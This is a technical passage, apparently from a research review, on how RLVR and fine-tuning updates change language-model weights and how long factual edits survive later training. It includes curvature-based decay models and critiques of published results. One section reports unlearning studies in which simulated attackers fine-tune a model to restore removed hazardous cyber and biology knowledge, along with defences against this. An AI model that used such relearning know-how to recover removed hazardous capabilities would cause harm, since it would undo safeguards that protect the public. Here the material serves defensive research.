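### Reinforcement learning and its small updates

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Plain gradient steps still lie in the span of the training keys, but in RLVR those keys come from the model's own answers, and each answer's gradient is scaled by a factor that depends on its reward.

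Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models before and after each kind of training. RLVR left 36% to 92% of the stored weights exactly as they were, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The contrast also appears between models with the same starting point:

| Starting model | Unchanged after SFT | Unchanged after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.6% | 79.9% |
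| Qwen3 14B Base | 18.8% | 68.3% |

RLVR also rotated the leading singular subspaces less and barely changed the singular values. Five RLVR runs that started from the same 1.5B model but used different data and algorithms tended to change the same weights. In one layer's second MLP matrix, 58.5% of the weights changed by either run in a pair were changed by both, compared with 45.3% expected by chance.

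Zhu and colleagues' explanation of these results has three parts. Reinforcement learning keeps the outputs of each new version of the model close to those of the previous version, which limits the size of each update. The structure of the pretrained weights steers the update away from the leading singular directions and towards directions of low curvature, where changing the weights has little effect on the loss. Limited numerical precision then hides the smallest changes. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises the same account and stresses that the limit on outputs restricts the size of an update but not its location.

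The third step involves bf16, the 16-bit number format in which developers usually store these models. It keeps only two or three significant digits, so a weight of 0.02 stays the same unless an update would change it by at least 0.00006. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They still think bf16's limited precision amplifies the sparsity rather than causing it, because their training software kept its running totals in a more precise format.

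Their mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements. It derives small rotations from small updates, so it would apply equally to a small SFT update. They also give the gap bound as ‖F‖ / δ, which omits the factor of 2 needed when δ is the gap before training. The earlier two-by-two example with a gap of 8 and an update of norm 2 violates this bound. The direction turns by 15 degrees, and the sine of that angle is 0.259, above the bound of 0.25.

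### Does reinforcement learning avoid the leading directions?

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about rotation in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*. They trained Llama and Qwen models on an arithmetic card game, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. In a plot for one matrix in the first layer, the rotation curves for the two stages coincided.

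This is weak evidence against Zhu and colleagues. Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so if both curves measure rotation from the original model, as the definition suggests, the second includes all the rotation in the first. The angles are also doubtful. The smallest was 25 to 30 degrees, although the method section describes comparing the full sets of left singular vectors. An angle that large would require an update with at least 42% of the trained matrix's spectral norm, far more than fine-tuning normally produces. The paper is an unfinished draft, with notes to its authors still in the text. One of its experiments suggests that the two stages differ, because putting the SFT model's singular vectors into the Llama model trained with reinforcement learning lowered its accuracy on a variant of the game from 16.2% to 10.6%.

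#### Size explains much of the contrast

Measurements covering updates of many sizes pose a more serious challenge. In *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and RLVR with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. They recorded which weights changed by more than 0.00001, then measured what share of those were in the tenth of weights most important to the matrix's leading singular components, which Zhu and colleagues call principal weights, and what share were in the smallest tenth. Each share would be 10% by chance. The table lists their results for one family of 1.5B models, sorted by update size. DeepScaleR and JustRL, two models trained with RLVR, also served as teachers.

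| Update | Size relative to the weights | Weights unchanged | Changed weights that are principal | Changed weights that are among the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, large-scale distillation | 11.9% | 3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| SFT, DeepScaleR comparison | 0.83% | 27% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| SFT, JustRL comparison | 0.72% | 29% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| RLVR, JustRL | 0.50% | 35% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| On-policy distillation, JustRL | 0.12% | 70% | 5.8% | 22.6% |
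| RLVR, DeepScaleR | 0.07% | 78% | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| On-policy distillation, DeepScaleR | 0.05% | 83% | 5.0% | 36.7% |

If the runs are sorted by update size, every other column in the table is in order too, regardless of the training method. JustRL, an unusually large RLVR update, looks almost like SFT. It changed the singular values about fourteen times as much as the matching SFT run, so reinforcement learning does not always preserve them.

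Number precision explains why size has this effect. A small change survives rounding only if the weight is also small, and principal weights tend to be large, so a small update will seem to avoid them even if training changes all weights equally. Shiromani's results support this. When SFT updated bf16 weights directly, without a more precise copy, 36% to 99% of the weights never moved, depending on the learning rate. Shiromani also repeated a published run of DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept a more precise copy of the weights during training. Rounding only the final weights left 47.8% of them unchanged, compared with 47.9% in the published model.

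One of Zhu and colleagues' strongest experiments has the same problem. They rotated or rearranged the weights of some layers without changing what the model computed, and the positions that training changed no longer matched those in an ordinary run. They concluded that the pretrained structure steers the updates, but either change also moves the small weights, so the visible changes would move with them even without steering.

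Training only some of the weights gives better evidence that location matters. Zhu and colleagues found that updating only non-principal or small weights closely reproduced ordinary RLVR, while updating only principal weights gave the worst results. In Yu and colleagues' test, training only the weights that an earlier distillation run had changed gave 35.1% on competition maths, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% for a random set of the same size. The advantage over random weights is modest. Numerical precision may also contribute to these results, because computing in bf16 rounds away small changes to large weights.

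#### Low curvature and fragile adapters

The claim that reinforcement learning prefers directions of low curvature has less support. Zhu and colleagues used principal weights as a substitute for measuring curvature directly. Shiromani measured how much an update changes a model's predictions and divided this by the effect of a random update of the same size. An update in low-curvature directions should have a ratio below 1, but the ratio was 5.4 to 5.7 for supervised fine-tuning and 388 to 1,508 for reinforcement learning.

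Part of this difference also comes from update size, since the ratio falls as SFT moves the weights further from their starting point. At equal update sizes, the ratio for the published reinforcement learning updates was only 1.2 to 4.5 times that of a controlled SFT run on a 7B model. Reinforcement learning still changes behaviour efficiently for the distance it moves the weights, but its total effect can be smaller. The SFT updates were about 15% of the weights' norm and the reinforcement learning updates about 0.1%. If random changes matter equally in both models, multiplying the ratio by the squared update size gives a total effect roughly 200 times larger for SFT.

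Zhu and colleagues also cited the failures of PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts from the leading singular components of W. Under RLVR, PiSSA did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed at high learning rates. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) reports that MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest components, also collapses. Avoiding the leading directions is therefore not enough to keep training stable. The proposed explanation, which Liu and colleagues describe, is that both methods scale their starting matrices by singular values.

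#### What holds up in controlled comparisons

Good evidence shows that reinforcement learning updates are typically small. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning updates had an average norm of about 0.03 and visibly changed 20% of weights, while SFT updates had an average norm of 7.4 and visibly changed 93%. But the training method alone does not determine the size of an update. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changes more and more weights as training continues. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 post-training sequences and found no clean geometric split between the methods. In one controlled comparison from the same starting model, the SFT and reinforcement learning updates were nearly identical in direction and size.

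When reinforcement learning followed SFT, Qi and colleagues found that its update was 0.4% to 17% as large as the combined change from both stages. Its mixing of the original singular directions was almost perpendicular to the SFT update, and in six of twelve cases it slightly reversed that update. If someone edits a model between the two stages, the reinforcement learning that follows will therefore probably change the weights less than SFT did.

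Training methods may differ more reliably in the shape of their updates than in the location. In Yu and colleagues' DeepScaleR comparison, the sixteen strongest components held 15% of the update's squared norm for SFT, 20% for RLVR and 29% for distillation. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast in LoRA, where reinforcement learning concentrated the adapter's strength in fewer directions over time at every learning rate they tried, while SFT spread it out at moderate learning rates.

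Liu and colleagues changed SFT into reinforcement learning step by step and found that the contrast appeared when they subtracted the average reward of all answers to the same problem from each answer's reward. It appeared even with a fixed set of answers, so the model did not need to write new ones during training. Subtracting the average largely cancels the part of the gradient that all the answers share. This cannot be the only way to produce a concentrated update, since on-policy distillation also produces one, using a teacher's feedback on each token instead of rewards.

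The other half of Zhu and colleagues' claim, that SFT disturbs the leading directions, has practical support. In *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Bao, Gu and colleagues (2026) removed the part of each update in finished SFT models that acted on the leading input directions of the original matrix, using enough directions to cover half of the matrix's squared norm. In Qwen2.5 7B trained on maths, this raised average scores by 2.9 points on maths and 2.3 points on other tasks. SFT evidently changes how the matrix acts on these directions, and much of that change is unnecessary. The result does not show that SFT affects these directions more than others.

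All these measurements have another limitation for edits, because they concern the leading singular vectors of W, which can differ from the directions that make up a fact's key. In Llama 3 8B, W turns 14,336 inputs into 4,096 outputs, so it maps at least 10,240 independent input directions to zero. A fact's key may have a large component in these directions, and later training can change how W acts on them without rotating the leading singular vectors.

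### What to expect for weight edits

No one appears to have published a test of weight edits under later reinforcement learning, so any prediction has to be based on the size and form of the updates. In the DeepScaleR comparison, the RLVR update was about eleven times smaller than the SFT update. If both were equally well aligned with a fact's key, direct overwriting would also be about eleven times smaller under RLVR. Key drift should be smaller too, because the earlier layers change less.

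Reinforcement learning has another advantage if the edited fact does not affect the reward. The gradient of the log-probability of a model's own answers averages to zero, because making some answers more likely makes others less likely. Weighting by reward leaves a consistent push only on words linked to the reward. If a model edited to name "Apple" as the developer of Windows Mobile does so in passing, without affecting the reward, those words contribute nothing to the update on average, whereas SFT on a text that names "Microsoft" pushes against the edit every time. The advantage disappears if the checking program penalises the edited answer, because reinforcement learning then trains the edit away directly.

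Some versions of reinforcement learning also penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy. The penalty helps preserve the edit if that copy contains it. If the reference is the unedited model, the penalty works against the edit wherever the two models' answers differ.

| Later training | What it does to the edited matrix | Expected survival of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Full SFT with Adam | Changes it mostly along directions the data uses, with some leakage | Lowest in ordinary fine-tuning, especially at high learning rates |
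| LoRA on the MLP matrices | Adds a few directions, partly random | Usually higher after one task, but falling with each merged adapter |
| LoRA on the attention matrices only | Nothing | Losses only from key drift and from changes outside the edited matrix |
| RLVR with a small update | Changes it slightly, in a few concentrated directions | Highest for facts unrelated to the reward |
| Long continued pretraining with weight decay | Changes many directions and shrinks the whole matrix | Low, even for edits in directions the data hardly uses |

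These predictions assume typical settings. A long RLVR run like JustRL could erase as many edits as a moderate SFT run, and SFT that updates bf16 weights directly at a low learning rate could erase very few. In Shiromani's experiments, the same training at a low learning rate moved the weights 1.5 to 14 times as far when a more precise copy of them was kept. Two studies of edit survival could therefore disagree because they used different precision settings and didn't report them.

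Concentrated updates should overwrite edited facts less evenly. An update from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) that has a few strong directions would leave most edited facts intact but could overwrite those whose keys align with those directions. The average survival rate would not show this, so a test should report results for each fact.

To compare the methods fairly, a researcher could make the same edits in several copies of one model, then train each copy with SFT, RLVR or on-policy distillation until all reach similar scores on the new task. The researcher would test the edits, rescale each update F to the same norm, and test them again. If the differences between methods disappear after rescaling, update size explains them. If they remain, the direction of the update matters as well.

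## How the curvature of the loss sets the speed of erasure

How fast later training undoes an edit depends partly on curvature, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If the fine-tuning loss rises steeply along the direction of an edit, gradient steps push the weights back and the edit soon disappears. An edit can last through long training if the loss is almost flat in its direction, because gradient steps barely push the weights back.

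### Exponential decay in a linear layer

A single linear layer shows this exactly. Suppose the fine-tuning data agrees with the layer as it was before the edit, so the target for each key k is Wk. The edited layer produces (W + Δ)k, which makes its error Δk. If the loss is half the average squared error, its gradient is ΔC_f, where C_f is the second-moment matrix of the fine-tuning keys. Each plain gradient step then multiplies the edit by I − ηC_f, and many small steps give

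Δ(τ) = Δ exp(−C_f τ)

where τ is the learning rate times the number of steps. The matrix exponential acts on each eigenvector of C_f separately. The part of the edit that responds to a direction with eigenvalue c shrinks to exp(−cτ) of its original size, so edits in busy directions vanish first.

For a one-fact edit, the residual r stays the same and only the read vector q shrinks. If the fact's key also stays the same, the retained strength is

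s(τ) = Σ qᵢ k*ᵢ exp(−cᵢτ)

In the three-dimensional example, C has diagonal entries 100, 1 and 0.01, and k* = (3, 1, 0.2). If the fine-tuning text uses the same directions as ordinary text, so that C_f = C, the edits decay as follows:

| Edit | s at τ = 0.01 | s at τ = 0.1 | s at τ = 1 | s at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | below 0.01 |
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
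| Projection onto third axis | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Projection that removes only the first axis | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Gradient descent diverges on this loss unless the learning rate is below 0.02, so reaching τ = 1 takes more than 50 steps. By then the minimum-norm edit is almost gone, because 90% of its response came from the busiest direction. The ROME edit gets 79% of its response from the quietest direction and keeps most of its strength.

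At least a fraction exp(−ετ) of an exact projection edit survives, where ε is the largest eigenvalue among the directions it keeps. Projection edits should therefore last longest, provided the projection is strict. The edit in the last row keeps a direction with eigenvalue 1 and fades much faster than ROME's. AlphaEdit's default projection in Llama 3 8B is closer to that edit's projection than to a strict one, so even this simple model does not guarantee that AlphaEdit's edits outlast ROME's. The experiments in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* often contradict the prediction that projection edits last longest.

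In this model, training corrects only errors that the edit caused, so the total change F = −Δ(I − exp(−C_f τ)) depends on the editing method. The earlier bounds on direct overwriting, which did not include r or q, instead used the same F for every method.

### What the prediction assumes

The prediction for projection edits depends on several assumptions:

- The fine-tuning text uses the same directions as the text behind C. If a specialised dataset raised the third eigenvalue from 0.01 to 1, the strict projection edit would retain 0.37 at τ = 1 instead of 0.99.
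- The fact's key does not move, which requires the earlier layers to stay the same.
- Training takes small, plain gradient steps without weight decay. Adam enlarges steps where gradients are small, which narrows the difference between busy and quiet directions.
- The loss is quadratic and equally sensitive to every direction of the layer's output.
- The fine-tuning targets agree with the unedited layer.

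The edit decays in the same way even if the new task's targets don't match the unedited layer's outputs. Suppose the targets are W_f k for some other matrix W_f, and someone trains an edited and an unedited copy of the layer on the same batches. The difference between the copies starts at Δ and still shrinks to Δ exp(−C_f τ). The new task also adds the same change to both copies, which can be larger than the edit but doesn't cancel it.

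The same subtraction is useful in a real model. If both copies train with the same data order and settings, subtracting their matrices removes most of the change that the new task would have caused anyway and shows how much of the edit remains. The separation is no longer exact, because a real loss is not quadratic and the edit also affects how other layers train.

### From squared error to a language model's loss

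In the linear layer, curvature depends only on the input direction. In a language model it also depends on the output direction, because later layers respond strongly to some changes in a layer's output and hardly at all to others. The Gauss-Newton matrix takes both into account:

G = average of JᵀHJ

Here J describes how the model's outputs change with the weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For a small weight change δ, written as one long vector, ½ δ·Gδ approximates the part of the change in loss due to curvature.

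One MLP matrix in GPT-J has about 67 million weights, so its G would have 67 million rows. A standard shortcut, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), replaces G with the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. One is C, the second-moment matrix of the keys. The other, S, is the second-moment matrix of the gradients at the layer's output. Let cᵢ and γⱼ be their eigenvalues. The part of an edit that reads eigenvector i of C and writes along eigenvector j of S has curvature cᵢγⱼ, so under plain gradient descent it shrinks as

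exp(−cᵢγⱼτ)

Xiao, Xu and colleagues derive this formula in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), assuming that the curvature stays fixed during training.

On the output side, the parts of r that later layers are most sensitive to disappear first, so r changes direction as it shrinks, and a rank-one edit generally does not stay rank one. The edit's effect on the answer could therefore fall faster than its size.

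Curvature also depends on which text we average over. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) used K-FAC to estimate curvature for OLMo-2 7B from about 20 million tokens. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text. Removing low-curvature components from the weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and damaged arithmetic and recall of facts, but logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text largely survived.

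Merullo and colleagues explain that the loss on each memorised passage has high curvature, but in different directions for different passages, so the average curvature over many passages is low. The same could be true of an edited fact, in which case training on unrelated text would hardly affect it, but training on text about that fact would affect it strongly.

### Editing along low-curvature directions

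*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) uses curvature to choose where to edit. It fine-tunes the model on the new facts, but before applying each gradient, it writes the gradient in the eigenvectors of C and S, sets the entries with a large cᵢγⱼ to zero, and converts the result back. The edit can then act on a heavily used input direction as long as it writes to an output direction that hardly affects the loss on ordinary text.

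Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit's allowed directions are a subset of the low-curvature directions when both null spaces are exact. If ΔK = 0 for the preserved keys K, the update Δ doesn't change the layer's output on any preserved example, so it doesn't change the model's output either. Then JΔ = 0 for each example, with Δ written as a vector, and so Δ·GΔ = 0. Since G has no negative eigenvalues, GΔ must also be zero. The converse fails because an update can change the layer's output without changing the model's output.

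The proof also bears on persistence, which CrispEdit did not set out to test. In the quadratic model, GΔ is the gradient that training applies to an edit Δ, so the edit does not decay if GΔ is zero on the fine-tuning data. An exact CrispEdit edit would then last as long as an exact AlphaEdit edit, and it could reach the same target with a smaller weight change because CrispEdit allows more directions.

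The subset relation can fail with the cutoffs used in practice. A direction with c = 0.005 passes AlphaEdit's cutoff of 0.01, but with γ = 100 its curvature is 0.5, which may be too high for CrispEdit. CrispEdit's main experiments removed the directions that accounted for 70% or 90% of the total curvature. The remaining directions could still account for up to 30%, so edits along them should decay slowly instead of lasting indefinitely.

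CrispEdit's reported advantage is that it better preserves the model's other abilities. After 3,000 zsRE edits, Llama 3 8B scored 76.0% on grade-school maths with CrispEdit and 45.5% with AlphaEdit, compared with 73.5% before editing. Edits also succeeded more often with CrispEdit, 80.5% against 70.1%, when the prompt asked the model to answer a question. Without that instruction, AlphaEdit did better on CounterFact, with 50.5% against 38.4%.

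Ikram and colleagues tested whether limiting later training to low-curvature directions preserves earlier learning. They trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing, filtering each update during the clothing training. At the same accuracy on clothing, avoiding the high-curvature directions of the digit loss preserved digit recognition better than avoiding heavily used input directions. The output side of the curvature therefore matters, at least in a small network. This protection works only if whoever trains the model later applies the filter.

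#### FisherEdit's weight-by-weight penalty

FisherEdit, by Yang and colleagues, uses curvature as a penalty instead of a cutoff. It adds λ Σ hᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ² to the editing objective, where Δᵢⱼ is the edit's change to a weight and hᵢⱼ is that weight's average squared gradient over 1,000 general knowledge questions. The sum approximates how much the edit changes the model's predictions if the edit is small and interactions between weights are negligible.

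On CounterFact, FisherEdit installed edits in Llama 3 8B about as reliably as AlphaEdit and preserved related facts slightly better (75.7% against 73.3%). In Qwen2.5 7B, success on paraphrased prompts rose from 64.2% to 71.1%.

Ignoring interactions between weights could make edits less durable. Suppose every fine-tuning key is a multiple of (1, 1). The keys then have no component along (1, −1), but their two entries have the same mean square. For a fact with the key (1, 0), a weight-by-weight penalty gives q = (1, 0), and in the decay model training eventually erases half of the response. ROME's formula approaches q = (1, −1), which training leaves intact. If C is diagonal and the output side is uniform, as in the three-dimensional example, FisherEdit's read vector points the same way as ROME's and decays at the same rate.

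### Why answers can hold steady and then fail

The decay model uses the curvature of the fine-tuning loss along the edit. But how much an update harms an edited fact depends on the curvature of that fact's own loss along the update. Training may therefore do little to reverse an edit, yet the edited fact could still be sensitive to the weight changes that training makes.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, studied this kind of sensitivity for general abilities by adding random noise to all the weights of chat models and measuring scores on general knowledge, maths, coding and safety. In Qwen2.5 7B, maths stayed at 84% and general knowledge at 76% until the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight. Coding declined gradually from 88% to 74% at 0.004, then fell to 11% at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. Chen and colleagues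 call the region of stable performance a basin.

The model's answer probabilities changed smoothly over the same range, but a benchmark that checks only the final answer does not detect this until a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. Chen and colleagues also found that a model's wording often changed within the basin while its answer remained correct, so the stability does not depend on every token keeping its rank.

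Basins were wider in larger models. The 0.5B Qwen2.5 model had hardly any basin, and the 32B model's was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's. This is consistent with *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, which found that edits generally faded more in smaller models, although the width of a basin for general abilities is not a direct measure of how stable a single fact is.

The direction of the change matters at least as much as its size. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tested. Fine-tuning directions fell between this extreme and random noise:

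| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 7B | Distance moved by the weights | Scores along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-context version | 152 | Similar to random noise |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 0.25 to 3.14, depending on the learning rate | Narrower basin than random noise |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 0.071 | Safety collapsed quickly, other abilities held |

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves the weights by about 251 in total, far more than any of these runs did. Chen and colleagues argue that the damage from random noise is an empirical upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Shiromani's measurements give a reason to doubt this, since supervised fine-tuning changed predictions more than five times as much as random updates of the same size. Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds in every direction, but only within a distance of about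 0.01.

A wider basin can reduce forgetting. Researchers pretrained a model of 127 million parameters with random noise added to its weights, which widened the basin, and then fine-tuned it on Alpaca. Its loss on text like its pretraining data rose by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model pretrained the ordinary way.

#### Applying this to an edit's margin

Let b be an edit's margin at full strength, meaning the new answer's lead in log-probability, and let a be the deficit if the edit were absent. If the margin changes in proportion to retained strength, it equals sb − (1 − s)a, and the answer flips when s falls below a / (a + b). For an edit that lies in a single direction with curvature c, this happens at

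τ = ln(1 + b/a) / c

With b = 4 and a = 2, the edit fails once s drops below one third. In the three-dimensional example, the minimum-norm edit fails at τ = 0.014 and the projection that removes only the first axis fails at τ = 1.2, while ROME fails at τ = 86 and the strict projection at τ = 110. By τ = 50, the strict projection edit's lead has fallen from 4 to 1.6, but a test of the top answer would show no change.

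In a single direction, doubling the initial lead from 4 to 8 increases the time to failure by only 46%, whereas using a direction with a tenth of the curvature makes it ten times as long. A larger lead still helps against damage that does not follow the decay model, such as a sudden change in the key.

These forecasts hold only in the region where a quadratic approximates the loss well. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that low curvature along an update guarantees nothing once the update leaves that region.

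### Evidence from unlearning

The closest experimental support for the decay model comes from unlearning, which trains a model to lose selected knowledge. Xiao and colleagues removed knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, then simulated an attacker trying to restore it. The attacker fine-tuned the model on 80% of the removed material and tested it on the other 20%, which shared as little information as possible with the training material.

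Xiao and colleagues split the model's internal activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Standard unlearning methods mostly changed the dominant components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less in the minor components. The pattern was the same with full fine-tuning and with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64. Their formula for the share recovered after T steps is

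1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a component and c is a constant. This is the decay model with variance in the role of curvature.

They then tried to keep unlearning out of the dominant components. Their starting point was MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to differ from the originals. An earlier filter called CIR removes dominant input and output directions from each weight update, much as a projection edit does. Their own addition, MCU, removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows accuracy after unlearning and then after relearning, where random guessing on the two hazardous-knowledge tests would score 25%:

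| Method | Hazardous cyber knowledge | Hazardous biology knowledge | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4%. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU without it helped much less, which suggests that restricting the weight update itself is particularly effective. The choice of directions also matters. Accuracy on the cyber questions recovered to 31.6% when Xiao and colleagues removed the dominant components, but to about 37% when they removed the same number of middle or random ones.

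The result supports the idea that changes in little-used directions resist later training, but it only partly applies to edits. The main measurements are of MLP layer outputs, while AlphaEdit restricts the inputs, although other parts of the MLP showed a similar pattern. An edit also has to keep producing one particular new answer, whereas unlearning only requires that the old answer stay lost. A shift in the fact's key can therefore break an edit without restoring an unlearned fact.

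#### Relearning and unrelated fine-tuning

Relearning attacks use text whose keys resemble those of the removed facts and whose targets ask for the old knowledge. The extreme case is training only on the edited fact with its old answer. C_f then equals k*(k*)ᵀ, and the decay model gives

s(τ) = exp(−‖k*‖²τ)

for every edit that initially hits its target. The read vector has dropped out, so a projection edit fades exactly as fast as a minimum-norm edit. Choosing directions that ordinary text hardly uses gives no protection here, because the training text uses the fact's own key.

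The attackers in Xiao and colleagues' experiments trained on facts related to the ones they tested, not on the tested facts themselves, so the choice of direction could still matter. Fine-tuning on unrelated text pushes against an edit less, because it corrects the edit only where the edit disturbs that text. It can still do damage, and Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning. Datasets rich in factual knowledge probably fall between unrelated text and a targeted attack. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* reports that edits faded more after training on such datasets, which the decay model would predict if the datasets' keys overlap more with those of the edited facts.

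## Measuring edit survival: protocols and results

Three studies have edited models, fine-tuned them and tested how well the edits survived. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng and colleagues installed up to 10,000 edits at a time in language models. Wen and Zhang mostly installed one edit at a time and compared edits with facts the model had learned in pretraining. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate images from text. All three studies found that fine-tuning usually weakens edits. Their more specific conclusions, such as which editing method produces the longest-lasting edits, are less reliable because some comparisons were uneven and some published tables contain errors.

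### Four models to compare

Cheng and colleagues and He and colleagues both work with four versions of each model: the base model, the edited model, the base model after fine-tuning, and the edited model after fine-tuning. It is tempting to leave out the fine-tuned model that never had an edit, but it shows what the test score would be if the edit had no effect left. Fine-tuning can change that score by itself, for example by making a common answer more likely. The share of the edit's effect that remains is

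(edited and fine-tuned − fine-tuned only) / (edited − base)

where each term is a test score. He and colleagues provide an example. They edited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 to show men and women equally often in certain jobs, and measured bias on a scale from 0 (equal numbers) to 1 (only one gender). For images of a CEO, the base model scored 0.88 and the edited model 0.50. Full fine-tuning on cartoon images gave 0.93 without the edit and 0.70 with it. The edit had first lowered bias by 0.38 and now lowered it by 0.23, so 61% of its effect remained. Comparing 0.70 with the base model's 0.88 would give only 47%, because fine-tuning had itself increased the bias.

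The unedited model's score matters for facts too. In one sample of 100 zsRE facts, unedited GPT-J scored 23.5% on the new answers. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and fine-tuning with DoRA, its zsRE score was 23.6%. The fine-tuned model was probably no better at giving the new answers than the unedited model, though its score alone would suggest that almost a quarter of the edits survived.

### Flips in both directions

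The average success rate can stay the same even when fine-tuning breaks many edits, because edits that failed at first may start to work. Suppose 800 of 1,000 edits succeed at first. After fine-tuning, 120 of them fail, and 40 of the 200 failed edits succeed. The success rate falls 8 points, from 80% to 72%, although fine-tuning broke 15% of the edits that had worked.

Cheng and colleagues introduced the edit flip ratio to measure this loss. It is the share of successful edits that fail after fine-tuning, 120 out of 800 in the example. Computing it requires a result for every edit, but the averages do set limits on it. If a is the success rate after editing and d is the drop caused by fine-tuning, the flip ratio lies between

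d / a and (d + 1 − a) / a

The lower limit applies if no failed edit starts working, and the upper limit if all of them do. In the example, the limits are 10% and 35%. For 10,000 CounterFact edits made to GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, full fine-tuning lowered the success rate only from 79.2% to 78.0%, but the flip ratio could have been anywhere from 1% to 28%.

Edits sometimes begin to work only after fine-tuning. In one of Cheng and colleagues' cases, the edit was meant to make "English" the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. They suggest that edits in the same batch had interfered with each other and that fine-tuning removed the interference. They also note that the answers that emerged this way were common words. A fine-tuned model without the edit might therefore give the same answer, which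 is another reason to test such a model.

Flips also occurred in the image experiments. He and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to avoid unsafe content such as violence and nudity, then asked people to judge its images for 50 prompts. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the number of safe images fell from 36 to 31, because seven became unsafe and two became safe.

#### Problems with the published flip ratios

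The flip ratios that Cheng and colleagues report for GPT-J are inconsistent with their success rates. MEMIT's 100 CounterFact edits had a 100% success rate before and after LoRA, so no edit can have flipped, but the reported flip ratio is 3%. AlphaEdit's success rate on 10,000 zsRE edits fell by 66.2 points after DoRA, but the reported flip ratio is zero. Only three of the table's 36 pairs of figures meet the limits above, and both figures are zero in all three.

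Different scoring explains part of the mismatch. If each of 100 edits either succeeds or fails, the success rate must be a whole-number percentage. MEMIT scored 86.03% on 100 zsRE edits to Llama 2, so the zsRE score evidently includes partial credit, probably for answers with some correct tokens. The CounterFact scores for 100 edits are all whole numbers, so partial credit doesn't explain the mismatch there.

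Cheng and colleagues attribute some of the high CounterFact flip ratios to edits that began to work after fine-tuning, but too few edits had failed beforehand to explain those ratios. For example, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits had succeeded before full fine-tuning, so the reported flip ratio of 18.2% would require the success rate to fall by at least 16.8 points. It fell by 3.0. The flip ratio is still a good measure, but the published values are not reliable enough to use.

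### Matching the amount of fine-tuning

An edit may disappear in one model and survive in another because the first model trained for longer. To control for this, researchers can match training runs by number of steps, by performance on the new task, or by how far the weights move. Matching by performance is useful for developers who want to know how many edits they will lose by teaching a model a given task. Matching by how far the weights move is better for studying why edits disappear.

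Wen and Zhang matched performance. For each task, they trained every edited GPT-2 XL model until it reached the same level:

| Fine-tuning task | Training data | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 60,000 samples of web text | Loss below 3.1 |
| Factual statements | 3,000 true CounterFact statements that the model had got wrong | Accuracy above 70% |
| Sentiment classification | 25,000 film reviews | Accuracy above 95% |
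| Following instructions | 10,000 questions or instructions with answers | Loss below 2.5 (main text) or 1.7 (appendix) |

These rules make the editing methods comparable within a task but not across tasks, because a loss of 3.1 on web text and an accuracy of 95% on film reviews have no common scale. The two thresholds given for the instruction task would require quite different amounts of training, so anyone repeating that experiment would have to check the code.

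Cheng and colleagues instead followed the recommended settings for each fine-tuning method. This is closer to what developers do, but the model then learns more with some methods than with others, which is a serious problem for some of their comparisons.

### Does AlphaEdit fade faster than MEMIT?

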